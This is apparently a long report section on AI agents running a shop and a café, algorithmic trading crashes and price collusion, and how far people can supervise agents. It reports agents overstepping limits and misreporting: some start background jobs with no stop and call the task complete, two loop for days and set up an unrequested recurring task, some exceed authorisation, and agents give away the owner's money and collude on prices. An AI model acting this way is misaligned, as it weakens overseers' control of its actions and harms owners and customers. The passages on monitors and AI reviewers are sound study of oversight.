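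Luna's first dismissal of an employee gives the clearest account of who makes the decisions. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months it only gave the worker repeated warnings and extra training, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Labs then told Luna to look for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

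People had direct control over the dismissal because they raised the question, approved the answer and acted on it, although Luna controlled most of the stock and prices. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes the company's AI-run businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but that doesn't describe this case well. A newer model didn't make the agent stricter either. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, it logged "no issue" after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

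It is hard to say how often people step in. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. etailment, citing Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a reply written in Luna's voice, said that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. That may be true, but Luna has lost track of its own decisions before.

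In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, found suppliers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, down from about $21,000 at the start, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Some of the spending was on setup, so these early figures may make the business look worse than it was.

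Mona's orders were often strange. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that they included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When records of old orders no longer fit, the agent forgets placing them. This would also explain how Luna lost its attendance policy. If she is right, better record-keeping might prevent many of these errors, as it did for Claudius.

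Andon Labs also has models invent businesses and run them with real money. Eight of the online businesses listed on its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The largest loss was $503, by a same-day printer of funeral programmes that had made two sales. Such businesses would have to do far better to meet Clark's forecast that autonomous companies will be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027.

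### Whose interests do the agents serve?

Claudius gave customers discounts and Luna gave staff days off, both at the owner's expense. Anthropic suspects that this comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The owner is also usually absent from the conversation in which someone asks for a favour. Korinek worried that delegates would keep some of the surplus for themselves, but these agents gave it to the people who asked.

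That may be good for the people who ask. According to etailment, Petersson sees Luna's kindness to employees as a good sign but says that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. An owner who wants higher profits could therefore switch to a harsher model, and customers and staff would get less without anyone writing a new policy on discounts or time off.

Luna's choice of suppliers also affects other businesses. The shop sells ceramics and children's books by local artists and traders, but an employee said that many of its other goods came mainly from Amazon. Amazon may have had the best prices. An agent can also order much more easily from a large website than from a workshop that takes orders by phone, which would give Amazon an advantage unrelated to the quality of its products.

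## What happens when automated systems trade and set prices with one another?

Automated systems can crash a market or keep its prices high without anyone intending it, even when each system follows a sensible rule. Programs that react to one another can drive a price further in one direction. Pricing programs can learn that undercutting a rival isn't profitable. Systems that share a model or have similar rules can all make the same move at once.

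In the shop and café trials, people could correct one agent at a time, but nobody can do that in a market where thousands of programs belong to different owners. Stock markets have the longest record of how such programs interact, since programs have sent most orders there for over a decade.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate these markets, explained the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary that follows the crash almost second by second.

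It began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad news about Greek debt had already made buyers cautious, and by 2:30 p.m. their standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on most days because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. The program finished in 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

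High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. Their constant trading also raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by trading among themselves, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived. The E-mini lost about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 through 2:44.

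By 2:45:13 the fast traders were largely trading with one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling by the same rule until about 2:51, but it did little damage once buyers had returned, and prices kept rising.

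By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. So many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. The only remaining offers were placeholders, which dealers post far from the real price to meet a duty to quote one. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, but more than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges cancelled them.

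Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) checked this with records that identified every account trading the E-mini. The 16 fastest accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their buying and selling also followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. The 2014 version of the paper was more critical of the high-frequency traders, concluding that they hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse by rushing to take the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could. This moves prices slightly sooner on a calm day, but adds to the fall when the market is already dropping.

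The role of the large sale is also in dispute. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price they offered. A study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders did sell that way. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. By the prosecutors' account, he was trying to profit from small price movements, not to crash the market.

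### Crashes too fast for people to stop

Much smaller crashes are common. Nanex called them mini flash crashes and counted one whenever a share's price moved at least 0.8% in one direction in under 1.5 seconds. American shares still had about a dozen a day in 2017, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that such events belong to a new "all-machine phase" of the market, in which people can no longer intervene. Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 of these events between 2006 and 2011 and singled out crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds. They attributed the events to crowding, which occurs because few strategies work at that speed, so many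 programs settle on the same one and flood the market with the same kind of order.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, doubted that crowding was the cause, since crowding should move the price through many small orders. They looked at 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008 and found that in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In more than 40% of all events, a single order, which a person could have sent, was enough to meet the 0.8% definition.

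Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, linked these crashes to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through one exchange's offers without waiting for better prices elsewhere. Braun and colleagues report that the 2012 paper linked 67.85% of events to such orders. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) reports that the SEC attributed most mini flash crashes to human error.

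Johnson and colleagues still seem right that nobody can step in within half a second. The crowding explanation looks much weaker, though it could hold for the events without a dominant order. Braun and colleagues haven't shown that people caused the other events, because programs send large orders too. Their data also recorded times only to the nearest second. A large order does little harm if enough other traders are waiting to take it. Goldman Sachs shares, which had many gaps between the prices on offer, had 124 of these events in 2008, while Apple's had nine. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) also describes liquidity, or how much others are ready to buy or sell near the current price, as the main factor.

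About a quarter of the events had nearly reversed after one trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the price change even after dozens of trades. This matters little to most investors, but someone who sold in that half-second got a bad price and may never have known why.

### A conversation with no end

Feedback can also be slow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email, their own computers and access to the chat service Discord, and let 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, tried four times to trap them in a loop.

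A researcher asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and the agent waited about three minutes and stopped. When asked to update a file and watch it for changes, the agent started two background programs with no instruction to stop, then reported the job as complete. On the third attempt, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but the conversation ended by itself after six minutes.

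On the fourth attempt, the researcher told two agents that whenever one posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and one of them scheduled a recurring task to check for new messages. The exchange ended only when their owner intervened.

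The loop wasted little, since 60,000 tokens is about two hours of a person's thinking by Epoch AI's estimate. It was also deliberate, and people had initiated most of what the agents did during the study. During an earlier "infinite loop", the alarmed owner shut an agent down, then found out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. But a rule to answer politely and ask a question, though harmless in one agent, can keep two agents replying to each other indefinitely. If each message had placed an order or changed a price, the loop could have done much more harm in nine days.

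### How can programs learn to keep prices high?

Rival shops would all earn more if none cut prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Cartels deal with this by agreeing on a price and punishing members who charge less. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms get a similar result without communicating.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which simple learning programs set the prices. Each program saw the prices from the previous round, chose a new one and received a profit. It had no way to send a message and no instruction to cooperate. For every combination of past prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, and updated that estimate after every round:

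**new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit now + d × best estimate for the next round)**

Here *a* sets how fast the program learns, and *d* sets how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose *a* is 0.1, *d* is 0.95, and keeping the price high earns 6 a round, which is worth 120 in the long run. The program's estimate for undercutting starts at 125, so it tries that and earns 10. But its rival then cuts prices too, and the program's best estimate for the next round is only 110. This attempt was therefore worth 10 + 0.95 × 110, or 114.5, and the program lowers its estimate for undercutting from 125 to about 124. After enough attempts the estimate drops below 120, and the program stops undercutting, even though it has no concept of a price war.

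To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues compared the programs' average profit with two benchmarks:

**profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

The competitive profit is what firms earn when each sets its best price for a single round, given the others' prices. The monopoly profit is what they would earn if they set prices together. If these are $100 and $150 and the firms earn $140, they gain $40 of the $50 difference, so the profit gain is 80%. With two firms, the simulations typically produced gains of 70% to 90%. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

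High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other retaliated with a cut of its own, and both then returned to the old price over several rounds, as a cartel would be expected to do.

Real shops may not work this way. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and no shop could afford to lose money for that long while its software trained. Abada and Lambin (2023) also found that such programs can end up with high prices because they explored too little, which looks like collusion but doesn't depend on punishment.

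The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public database, so rivals can easily watch one another. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Adoption raised profit margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

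Stations without competitors did not gain, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand better. Margins also took about a year to rise, which is consistent with the programs having to learn but doesn't show what they learned. An engineer could have written a rule on the first day to match any price cut within minutes, which would leave rivals with no reason to cut. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in its margin adds only about 2 cents a litre at the pump.

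### Language models as price-setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training that Calvano's programs needed. The models' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war. Small, innocent-looking differences in the instructions changed how far prices rose, so a shop owner could raise prices by accident by rewording a request.

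Firms can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and could remember earlier rounds. The firms came to specialise in different products without messaging one another. The paper used the same set-up to test ways of governing such collusion.

Collusion can also develop between a platform and its sellers, at the expense of customers' agents. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. For example, because shopping agents tend to take the first offer, a platform could earn more by promoting sellers who reply quickly, and those sellers could then charge more without any deal with the platform.

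These are all simulations, and a real seller also faces new competitors, changing costs and customers who go elsewhere. But many sellers on Amazon's marketplace already use programs that adjust prices automatically, and a shop could use a language model to set its prices today.

### When everyone's system does the same thing

Automated systems can fail together, even without feedback or learning, if they respond to the same signal. Suppose each of 20 dealers has a program that stops trading on one day in 20. The chance that all 20 stop on a given day is practically zero if they stop for unrelated reasons, but one in 20 if they all respond to the same signal. Something like this happened among share dealers in the Flash Crash, even though their firms had written separate programs with slightly different limits.

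Shared models could make this more common. Two firms that rent the same language model may give it different instructions and still get the same mistaken reading of a news story. There is little direct evidence from markets yet. Braun and colleagues found eight mini flash crashes in the shares of six energy companies within one second on 10 December 2008, but programs might have reacted separately to the same news. Such clusters were rare in their data, though they cite later research in which simultaneous moves became more important.

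### Halts, order limits and competition law

The five-second pause in the E-mini is the best evidence for trading halts. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The regulators credited the pause with easing the selling and attracting buyers, although nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such pauses.

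The dealers' own automatic pauses had the opposite effect. An exchange's pause stops everyone from trading until there is a common price, but a dealer who pauses alone leaves the others with one fewer buyer. The effect of a pause may therefore depend more on who calls it than on how long it lasts.

None of the existing market-wide halts was triggered on 6 May. Within months, regulators had introduced five-minute pauses for any large share that moved 10% in five minutes, and they later added bands that block trades too far from recent prices. These rules make sales at a penny very unlikely, but they haven't ended flash crashes. The pound lost almost 10% in a flash crash in October 2016, and American shares had another in February 2018. Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in about 470 shares and funds made it hard to tell what some funds were worth.

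Trading halts are meant to give people time to notice that a price is wrong. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts stopped American trading on four days, but prices fell further because the bad news was real. Mini flash crashes are over before any five-minute rule applies, and most involve a price change of only around 1%, which is too small to trigger a halt.

Order limits act before a trade rather than after prices fall. They could catch the single large orders that Braun and colleagues found, but they would have missed the sale that set off the Flash Crash, because the fund's program sold its 75,000 contracts in small pieces. The average E-mini trade that day was about five contracts. A limit on total selling per minute, or a rule to stop when the price falls too far, would have been more useful.

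Limits also work only if they cover the system that fails. American brokers had to have such controls by 2011, but in August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its controls didn't link the faulty system's orders to a cap on the firm's total exposure.

Rules can encourage the orders that cause trouble. Rule 611 gives traders a reason to use the sweep orders that Golub and colleagues blamed. The SEC adopted the rule in 2005 to restrict trades at worse prices than another exchange is offering, and proposed to rescind it in a 2026 Federal Register notice. Rescinding it would remove that reason, but traders could still send large orders into a thin market.

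Competition law is least effective against learned coordination, because it depends on finding an agreement. In the United States and the European Union, firms may generally watch each other's prices and respond as they like, provided they don't agree on prices or knowingly coordinate them. The law works well enough when people use software to carry out an agreement. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with agreeing on prices with rivals and writing code to apply them. The law can also apply to a software supplier that competitors share. The department sued RealPage in 2024 for using landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors, and in 2025 the company agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data.

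Calvano's programs exchanged no data except public prices, and nobody told them to cooperate, so a prosecutor would find neither an agreement nor an intention to make one. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed that the law instead ban pricing programs with certain properties. An authority could test for these properties by running a program, cutting a simulated rival's price and seeing whether the program retaliates. But firms in healthy competition also cut prices when their rivals do, so the test would have to distinguish punishment from an ordinary attempt to keep customers.

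## How closely can people supervise machine actions?

People can examine only a small fraction of what busy agents do, so close supervision depends on picking out the actions that matter and paying attention to them, both of which are difficult. A trading halt gives people time by stopping every machine at once, but a company can't keep halting its own agents, and most of their mistakes don't produce a clear signal like a falling price.

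### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that even if people could eventually understand anything a machine did, they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished, when criticism would be useless. He compared them to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car has already hit the wall.

Wiener also thought that an off switch wasn't enough, because people need information to know when to use it. Some patients with nerve damage have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel where their legs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is slow, since the owner could have stopped it on any day but didn't know there was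 a reason to.

Wiener's best example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a checkers program that could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

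Even if Samuel is right that a machine's aims come from people, that doesn't answer Wiener's point that people may intervene too late. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in the Flash Crash followed its owner's rule exactly, and it still did damage before anyone intervened. Samuel's description also fits today's agents less well than it fitted his own program, because they learn most of their behaviour in training rather than from written rules.

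### How do people supervise agents at work?

Anthropic published figures on human supervision of AI agents in February 2026, using two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude labelled 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

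The 73% figure for calls with a person involved is probably too high. When staff checked Claude's labels, it was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. For example, an agent that moderates customers' messages reads a lot of human text, but those customers aren't supervising it. If the labels were otherwise right, at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no person involved. But some of Anthropic's customers may review their agents' work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

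People were involved less often in more complex tasks. Claude classified calls as involving a person 87% of the time on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of the time on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes tedious when a task has hundreds.

The second source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts to when it stops.

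Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each step before it happens to monitoring the agent's work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may also be supervising less. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one beforehand and so has little need to interrupt, as Anthropic points out. The higher interruption rate may mean only that experienced users now make the same corrections later. They may also be giving Claude harder work, which needs more correcting. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

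The two trends may come from different sessions. Anthropic reports average rates of automatic approval and interruption, but these don't show how often people interrupt an agent while automatic approval is on. The experienced users are also unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

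Ruling out either interpretation requires knowing how many mistakes people missed. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its users catch. Anthropic's records of its own staff come closest to measuring results. Between August and December 2025, staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can intervene less without getting worse work, although Claude again judged whether the tasks succeeded.

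The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. In a turn that long, an agent can take many actions that nobody checks as they happen.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These questions help a busy supervisor, but an agent that confidently misunderstands its instructions won't ask them.

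All of this evidence comes from one provider, and Claude labelled the data. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that users may be slower to trust agents in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### How many actions can one person check?

Verification capacity is the amount of machine work that people can check in a given time, well enough to take responsibility for it. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. That person can check 960 actions in an eight-hour day, less than 1% of the total, so the company would need 105 reviewers to check everything.

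If 0.8% of the 100,000 actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, one person could check all 800 in six hours and 40 minutes. But a program would have to find those 800 first, because no person can read through them all. The program's errors would greatly affect the workload.

| What people check | Actions a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 104 |
| Irreversible actions, sorted perfectly | 800 | 0.8 |
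| Flagged actions, if the program finds 95% of irreversible ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 5,720 | 6 |
| Flagged actions, if it finds 95% and wrongly flags 0.2% | 958 | 1 |

A program that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary actions produces 4,960 false alarms a day, over six times the number of irreversible actions it finds. It also misses 40 irreversible actions. One person could review each day's flags only if the program wrongly flagged no more than about one ordinary action in 500.

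The 0.8% figure won't apply everywhere. Agents that send messages or make payments all day will take many more irreversible actions than agents that edit files. If the number of actions doubled every four months, the 800 would become 6,400 within a year, and the company would need seven reviewers even with perfect sorting.

Some important mistakes would be among the 99,200 actions that nobody checks, and a mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have reversed the decision to make any one crate, but the loss came from all the crates together, so a reviewer who looked at one crate for 30 seconds would have found nothing wrong.

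### Do people notice the mistakes they check for?

The arithmetic holds only if a person is as alert for the 960th check as for the first. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the evidence they have shows that the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that doctors were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when given wrong advice than when given none.

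In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A legal right to have a person review an automated decision protects people less if the reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

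Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Someone reviewing an agent's log for mistakes may also be looking for something rare, though reading a log is different from searching an image. If 1% of the 800 irreversible actions were mistakes and the reviewer missed 30% of them, two or three would get through each day. A more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes, but people might miss a larger share of them.

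A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests for permission. A perfect reviewer would approve 93% if that share of the requests were sensible, but so would someone who refused 7% at random without reading any. Judging how well people supervise agents therefore requires checking whether they refuse the right requests.

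*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test companies' claims of human supervision. A bank that claims a person approves each of an agent's important actions would have to show that person exactly what the action will affect. Evidence of "reflexive acceptance" in the approval logs would disprove the claim. The working draft gives no threshold for reflexive acceptance, but response times would be a reasonable start, since a person who approves a loan application in two seconds can't have read it.

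For decisions made in milliseconds, such as whether to accept a card payment, Hsu and colleagues rely on setting limits in advance and notifying someone afterwards. When an agent does a whole job and asks for help if it runs into trouble, they think the handover is the risky part, presumably because the person has to take over a difficult case without having seen how it began.

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorised, in some cases without staff noticing until afterwards.

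### Waiting for a reviewer

Programmers already check each other's work routinely. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main code. Every week Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 pull requests that agents wrote and people reviewed, according to Hsu and colleagues. If each review took 30 minutes, that would be 650 hours of work a week, enough to occupy about 16 people full-time. At five minutes each, about three people could do it. We can't tell from the count alone which estimate is closer, or how many mistakes the reviewers found.

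Agents can submit changes faster than people can read them. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, found that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests than teams with little, and that their reviews took 91% longer. Part of the increase in review time is probably time spent waiting in a queue. Teams that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways, so the figures don't prove that AI caused the delay, but longer reviews are what one would expect when the amount of code doubles without a matching increase in reviewers.

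Clark described a similar change at Anthropic in his Oxford lecture. As the amount of code "exploded", people moved into what he called a verification layer on top of the agents' work. The company put more effort into testing tools and ways of showing people what the agents were doing. A persuasive memo can't be checked with a test suite, so staff also had to work out how to mark which parts of a strategy document Claude had written and which a person endorsed.

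Clark also said that one of the company's largest tasks is working out how people can "get out of the way" of AI systems, because people often slow them down. This is hard to reconcile with a bigger role for human checking. A company can shorten a review queue by hiring reviewers, improving its tests or letting more changes through unread, and the last option requires no extra money or work up front.

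### A race between two costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* turns this problem into a model. It ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For a task at position *i*,

**cost to automate = i / K**

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can reuse. A company hands the task to an agent when this cost drops below *w*, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. If *K* doubles, every task becomes half as expensive to automate. Checking the result costs

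**cost to verify = w × t / S**

where *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out about some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. The company checks the work only if this costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to pay.

These two conditions divide work into four groups.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
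|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The danger lies in the runaway risk zone, where companies have a reason to use agents but none to check them. The agents then aim for whatever the company measures. For example, a support agent scored on closed complaints might close many without resolving them. The company's figures would improve while its customers got less of what they wanted. The paper calls this "counterfeit utility" and predicts more of it as computing power grows, because people can't speed up their checking to match.

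Suppose agents are cheaper for 40% of tasks, and people can check half of all tasks, whether easy or hard to automate. Then 20% of tasks are automated and unchecked. If *K* doubles, agents become cheaper for 80% of tasks, and the share that is automated and unchecked rises to 40%, even though people can still check half of all tasks.

People might also get worse. In the model they gain experience by doing the work themselves and gradually lose it again, so experience settles at

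**S = (time spent on the work + time spent practising) / rate of loss**

If agents take over half the work and people don't make up for the lost practice, *S* eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop" because the tasks that companies automate first are often the ones that trained their junior staff. Experts may speed up the process, because their corrections are good training data for the agents that replace them.

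The claim about junior staff is plausible, and the radiologists' results support the idea that inexperienced people are poor checkers. But the paper doesn't estimate either cost from data. It concludes that automation grows faster than checking because it assumes that *K* grows without limit while *S* is held back.

The formula for the cost of checking is also doubtful. It multiplies the checker's wage by the whole wait for a result, on the grounds that someone remains responsible throughout. For a loan officer on $50 an hour who approves a three-year loan, that is about 6,000 working hours, or $300,000 before dividing by experience. But the officer can approve another loan the same afternoon. The cost of the wait depends on how much the bank could lose, which the formula leaves out. The model therefore overstates the cost of checking slow, low-stakes work and may understate it for quick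 decisions that can ruin someone.

In the paper's main argument, experience makes checking cheaper, so losing experience makes it more expensive. An extension of the model implies the opposite, because an expert's pay rises faster than their skill there. Letting pay rise as experts become scarce could fix this, but the paper leaves the full treatment for a later version.

The paper's measure of danger is also flawed. It subtracts the share of tasks people can afford to check from the share agents can do cheaply. In the example above, this gap starts at 40% minus 50%, or −10 points. The model's equation for how far agents drift from what people want counts only positive gaps, so it predicts no drift, although a fifth of all tasks are already unchecked. The paper acknowledges that the unchecked share is what creates the risk, and uses the gap as a rough gauge of it.

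In *Import AI 447*, Clark called the paper fun but suspected that AI had produced parts of it, particularly the economic theory, which seemed to him mostly for show. He admitted there was no way to know. The paper does thank four chatbots and credits its human authors with "intent and verification". By his May lecture, though, Clark was describing the paper's central idea as what he saw happening at Anthropic.

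### When can AI do the checking?

AI helps most with supervision when it can compare the work with something outside itself. A test suite can run an agent's code, and a program can match its payments against the bank statement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives mathematical proofs and protein structures as cases where people can safely use an answer without understanding how the AI found it, because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. These checks can run on every action, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, so people still have to decide what counts as a correct result.

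Having one model judge another's work is riskier. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a second model misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. If the two models learned from similar data and share the same misunderstandings, the second might miss 60% instead, and 60 would get through. The company's list of approved tasks would look reassuring in both cases. The paper's model includes a large penalty for shared errors, but the paper assumes the size of that penalty rather than measuring it. It may help to use a checker from another developer, or to give the checker information that the agent didn't have.

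AI can also sort actions so that people see fewer of them. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks agents from taking drastic steps on a vague request. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that only a small share of its agents' actions need to go to an AI reviewer, because fixed lists of permitted commands and isolated workspaces handle many others. Its engineers ran the same test cases repeatedly to find those where the reviewer's verdict varied, such as an action it allowed six times and blocked four. They usually traced the variation to unclear instructions. Repeated runs can reveal this confusion, but not mistakes that the reviewer makes every time.

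People can look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of what the AI reviewer let through. Suppose one person spends a day checking 960 of the roughly 99,000 actions that the sorting program didn't flag, and finds nothing wrong. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of those actions were mistakes. There could still be around 300 mistakes a day, and this estimate holds only if the person would have recognised a mistake.

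## How do automated decisions change public services and everyday life?

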